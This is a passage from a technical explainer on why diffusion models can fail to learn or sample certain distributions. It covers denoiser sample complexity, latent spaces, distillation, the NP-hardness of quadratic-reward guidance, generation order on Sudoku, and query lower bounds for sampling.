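A one-neuron denoiser with weight vector w starts in a random direction, so its overlap with v is about 1/√d. On average, each training step changes this overlap in proportion to its (k* − 1)-th power, where k*, the "diffusion information exponent", is the lowest order of statistics that is both present in the data and usable by the denoiser. For v, k* is 4, so the change is proportional to the cube of the overlap. With d = 1,024, the initial overlap is about 0.03 and its cube is about 0.00003, so progress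 is very slow at first.

For k* of 3 or more, the number of samples needed is about d^(k*−1), up to logarithmic factors. The denoiser finds u after a nearly linear number of samples but needs at least about d³ to find v. Earlier work suggests that another polynomial-time method could find v with about d² samples. However, if λ and ν are positively correlated, learning u helps the denoiser find v, and a nearly linear number of samples is enough as long as the initial overlaps with u and v have the same sign.

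A grayscale CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million and d³ about a billion. The U-Net needed only 1,000 steps to start using higher-order structure. Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that even a d² threshold would not fully explain this speed, and attribute the mismatch to the complete separation of simple and higher-order structure in their idealised case. The correlated version is a plausible model of images, but the experiment does not test whether images have such correlations. It also does not show that images lack a hard range, because a network can start learning higher-order structure quickly and still miss some of it.

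The same work describes a training failure that occurs without any computational barrier. Even when the one-neuron denoiser has exactly the functional form of the true score, ordinary gradient descent can shrink its weights to zero and never find v. Keeping the weight vector w at length 1 prevents this, and wide two-layer networks can also avoid it. A denoiser's near-zero output may therefore result from the training method rather than computational hardness, which is another reason for caution about the test on sparse matrices.

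Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* that masked diffusion models trained less stably than autoregressive ones on tasks that included linear regression, which has fast classical algorithms. A variant that generates from left to right within blocks matched the autoregressive models' stability on regression.

### Latent spaces, distillation and repeated passes

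Some theorems, such as the one about Ising models with embedded signatures, cover every efficient learner. They apply to any combination of practical training methods, but only for their artificial target distributions. The theorems about score matching are narrower, and each departure from plain score matching changes what they imply.

Many image generators run the diffusion in a latent space, after an encoder network replaces each image with a smaller array of numbers. Chickering and colleagues, for example, compress images of 512 × 512 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid. Montanari and Vu's theorems then apply to the distribution of these arrays. An encoder that turned uuᵀ into u would remove the gap in the sparse example, as diffusing the hidden vector does. But an encoder can also create a gap by turning u into uuᵀ. A hard range in pixel space would therefore not be enough to predict failure in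 latent space.

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce in a few steps the outputs that a teacher diffusion model produces in many. The student need not be a denoiser, so theorems about denoisers do not apply to it directly. However, if the teacher's samples have collapsed, a student that copies it faithfully will produce collapsed samples too. Additional training on real data could in principle correct this.

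Montanari and Vu's results hold for any denoiser that meets their conditions, however it was trained, so repeated passes through the training set do not affect them. Repeated passes do matter for Bardone and colleagues' sample counts, which were derived for training that uses a fresh example at every step. Drawing many outputs and keeping the best will usually yield a good one within a few thousand attempts if one output in a thousand is good, but it does not help if every output is close to the zero matrix.

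### Guidance

Guidance steers a trained model towards outputs with a high reward r(x), such as images that match a description. The new target is proportional to μ(x)e^{r(x)}. If the reward is linear, r(x) = b·x, then by Bayes' rule the new denoiser is m(y + b, t). The original diffusion therefore samples from the new target if it starts at b instead of 0 and m is exact. For example, when x is +1 or −1 and b = 0.5, the probability of +1 rises from 50% to 73%.

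*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) proves that linear rewards are tractable in general, but that some very simple quadratic rewards are intractable unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm. The intractable rewards have the form −c(a·x)² with c > 0. For example, suppose x consists of d independent random signs, the entries of a are whole numbers, and c is at least d. A good sampler would nearly always return signs with a·x = 0 if any exist. Such signs divide the numbers in a into two groups with equal sums, so the sampler would solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard, even though denoising the original x takes only one tanh per coordinate.

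That is a worst-case result, and typical rewards may be much easier. *ReGuidance* (2025) observes that leading guidance methods work very well on face images, which are highly redundant and vary in relatively few ways, but it also finds natural rewards for which existing methods fail. Good-looking outputs also do not prove that a method samples correctly. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that guidance can miss the intended distribution even for simple mixtures.

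### Autoregression and the order of generation

Autoregressive models, which do not denoise, can also face hard predictions. Suppose a document contains a 2,048-bit number followed by its two prime factors. A left-to-right model must factor the number to predict what follows. If the factors came first, the model would only have to multiply them to predict the number.

Kim and colleagues give examples that do not rely on cryptography. Some tokens, the "latents", are random, and each of the others records a simple fact about a few latents, such as whether two of them differ. Generating the latents first is easy. But a masked diffusion model must also learn to infer hidden latents from a random selection of these facts, which is a planted constraint problem. In the related problem of recovering a hidden five-colouring of a graph, physicists predict that recovery is hard when vertices have between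 about 13.2 and 16 neighbours on average.

A model trained on all these problems does not have to solve the hard ones when it generates. On Sudoku, Kim and colleagues' masked diffusion model solved 6.9% of puzzles when it filled in the cells in random order, and 89.5% with the same weights when it started with the cells where its most likely digit had the largest lead over the second. An autoregressive model with seven times as many parameters, trained with information about a good order, solved 87.2%. The training loss on random orders would have been a poor predictor of what the diffusion model could generate here. Choosing the order by confidence does not always help, as the XORSAT example showed.

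### Too few samples and too few queries

A shortage of data can cause failures that look like computational hardness. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) predicts that diffusion models trained on too little hierarchical data produce outputs whose parts fit together locally but not as a whole. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) finds that a model trained on a small set denoises its training images better than new ones at intermediate noise levels. Xu and colleagues' gap also appears at intermediate noise levels, so the cause cannot be identified from the noise level alone. More training data would help if the cause were a data shortage, but it would not remove a computational barrier.

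A sampler may also make too few calls to its denoiser. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* proves that sampling in d dimensions takes at least about √d score queries, even if the total variation error may be as large as 0.99. The proof uses a mixture of Gaussians with an unknown number of centres, which can be exponential in d. A query is useful only if its noise level suits the number of centres, and each noise level suits only numbers within a factor of roughly e^√d of one another. Covering all possibilities therefore takes about √d noise levels. The best known algorithm under the same assumptions needs about d queries, so the minimum number is still unknown.

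This bound limits information rather than computation, because the sampler may compute for as long as it likes between queries. It applies only to samplers that get all their information about the target from score queries. A distilled student can store information about the target in its weights, so the bound does not rule out a one-step student. The bound also does not give the number of steps needed for a particular data set. A colour CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the square root of its dimension is about 55, yet Xu and colleagues generate good images with 35 network evaluations. Their result does not contradict the bound, which concerns the worst possible target and omits constants and logarithms.

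### What greater capability changes

A more capable model is still a program, so if no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a problem, a larger network or a longer chain of reasoning cannot solve it at all sizes in polynomial time. But most of the barriers discussed here are conjectures, and capable models can help disprove them, as GPT 5.6 did with the general low-degree conjecture.

Capable models can also avoid a computational barrier by generating samples without solving the hard problem. Given a few sparse rank-one matrices, a language model could identify their shared form, uuᵀ, and write a short program that generates new ones perfectly. Denoising and posterior sampling would remain just as hard, but the program would not need to do either.

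An efficient learner cannot always find the underlying structure. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient learner can find the secret direction of the Gaussian pancakes or the secret key behind the embedded signatures.
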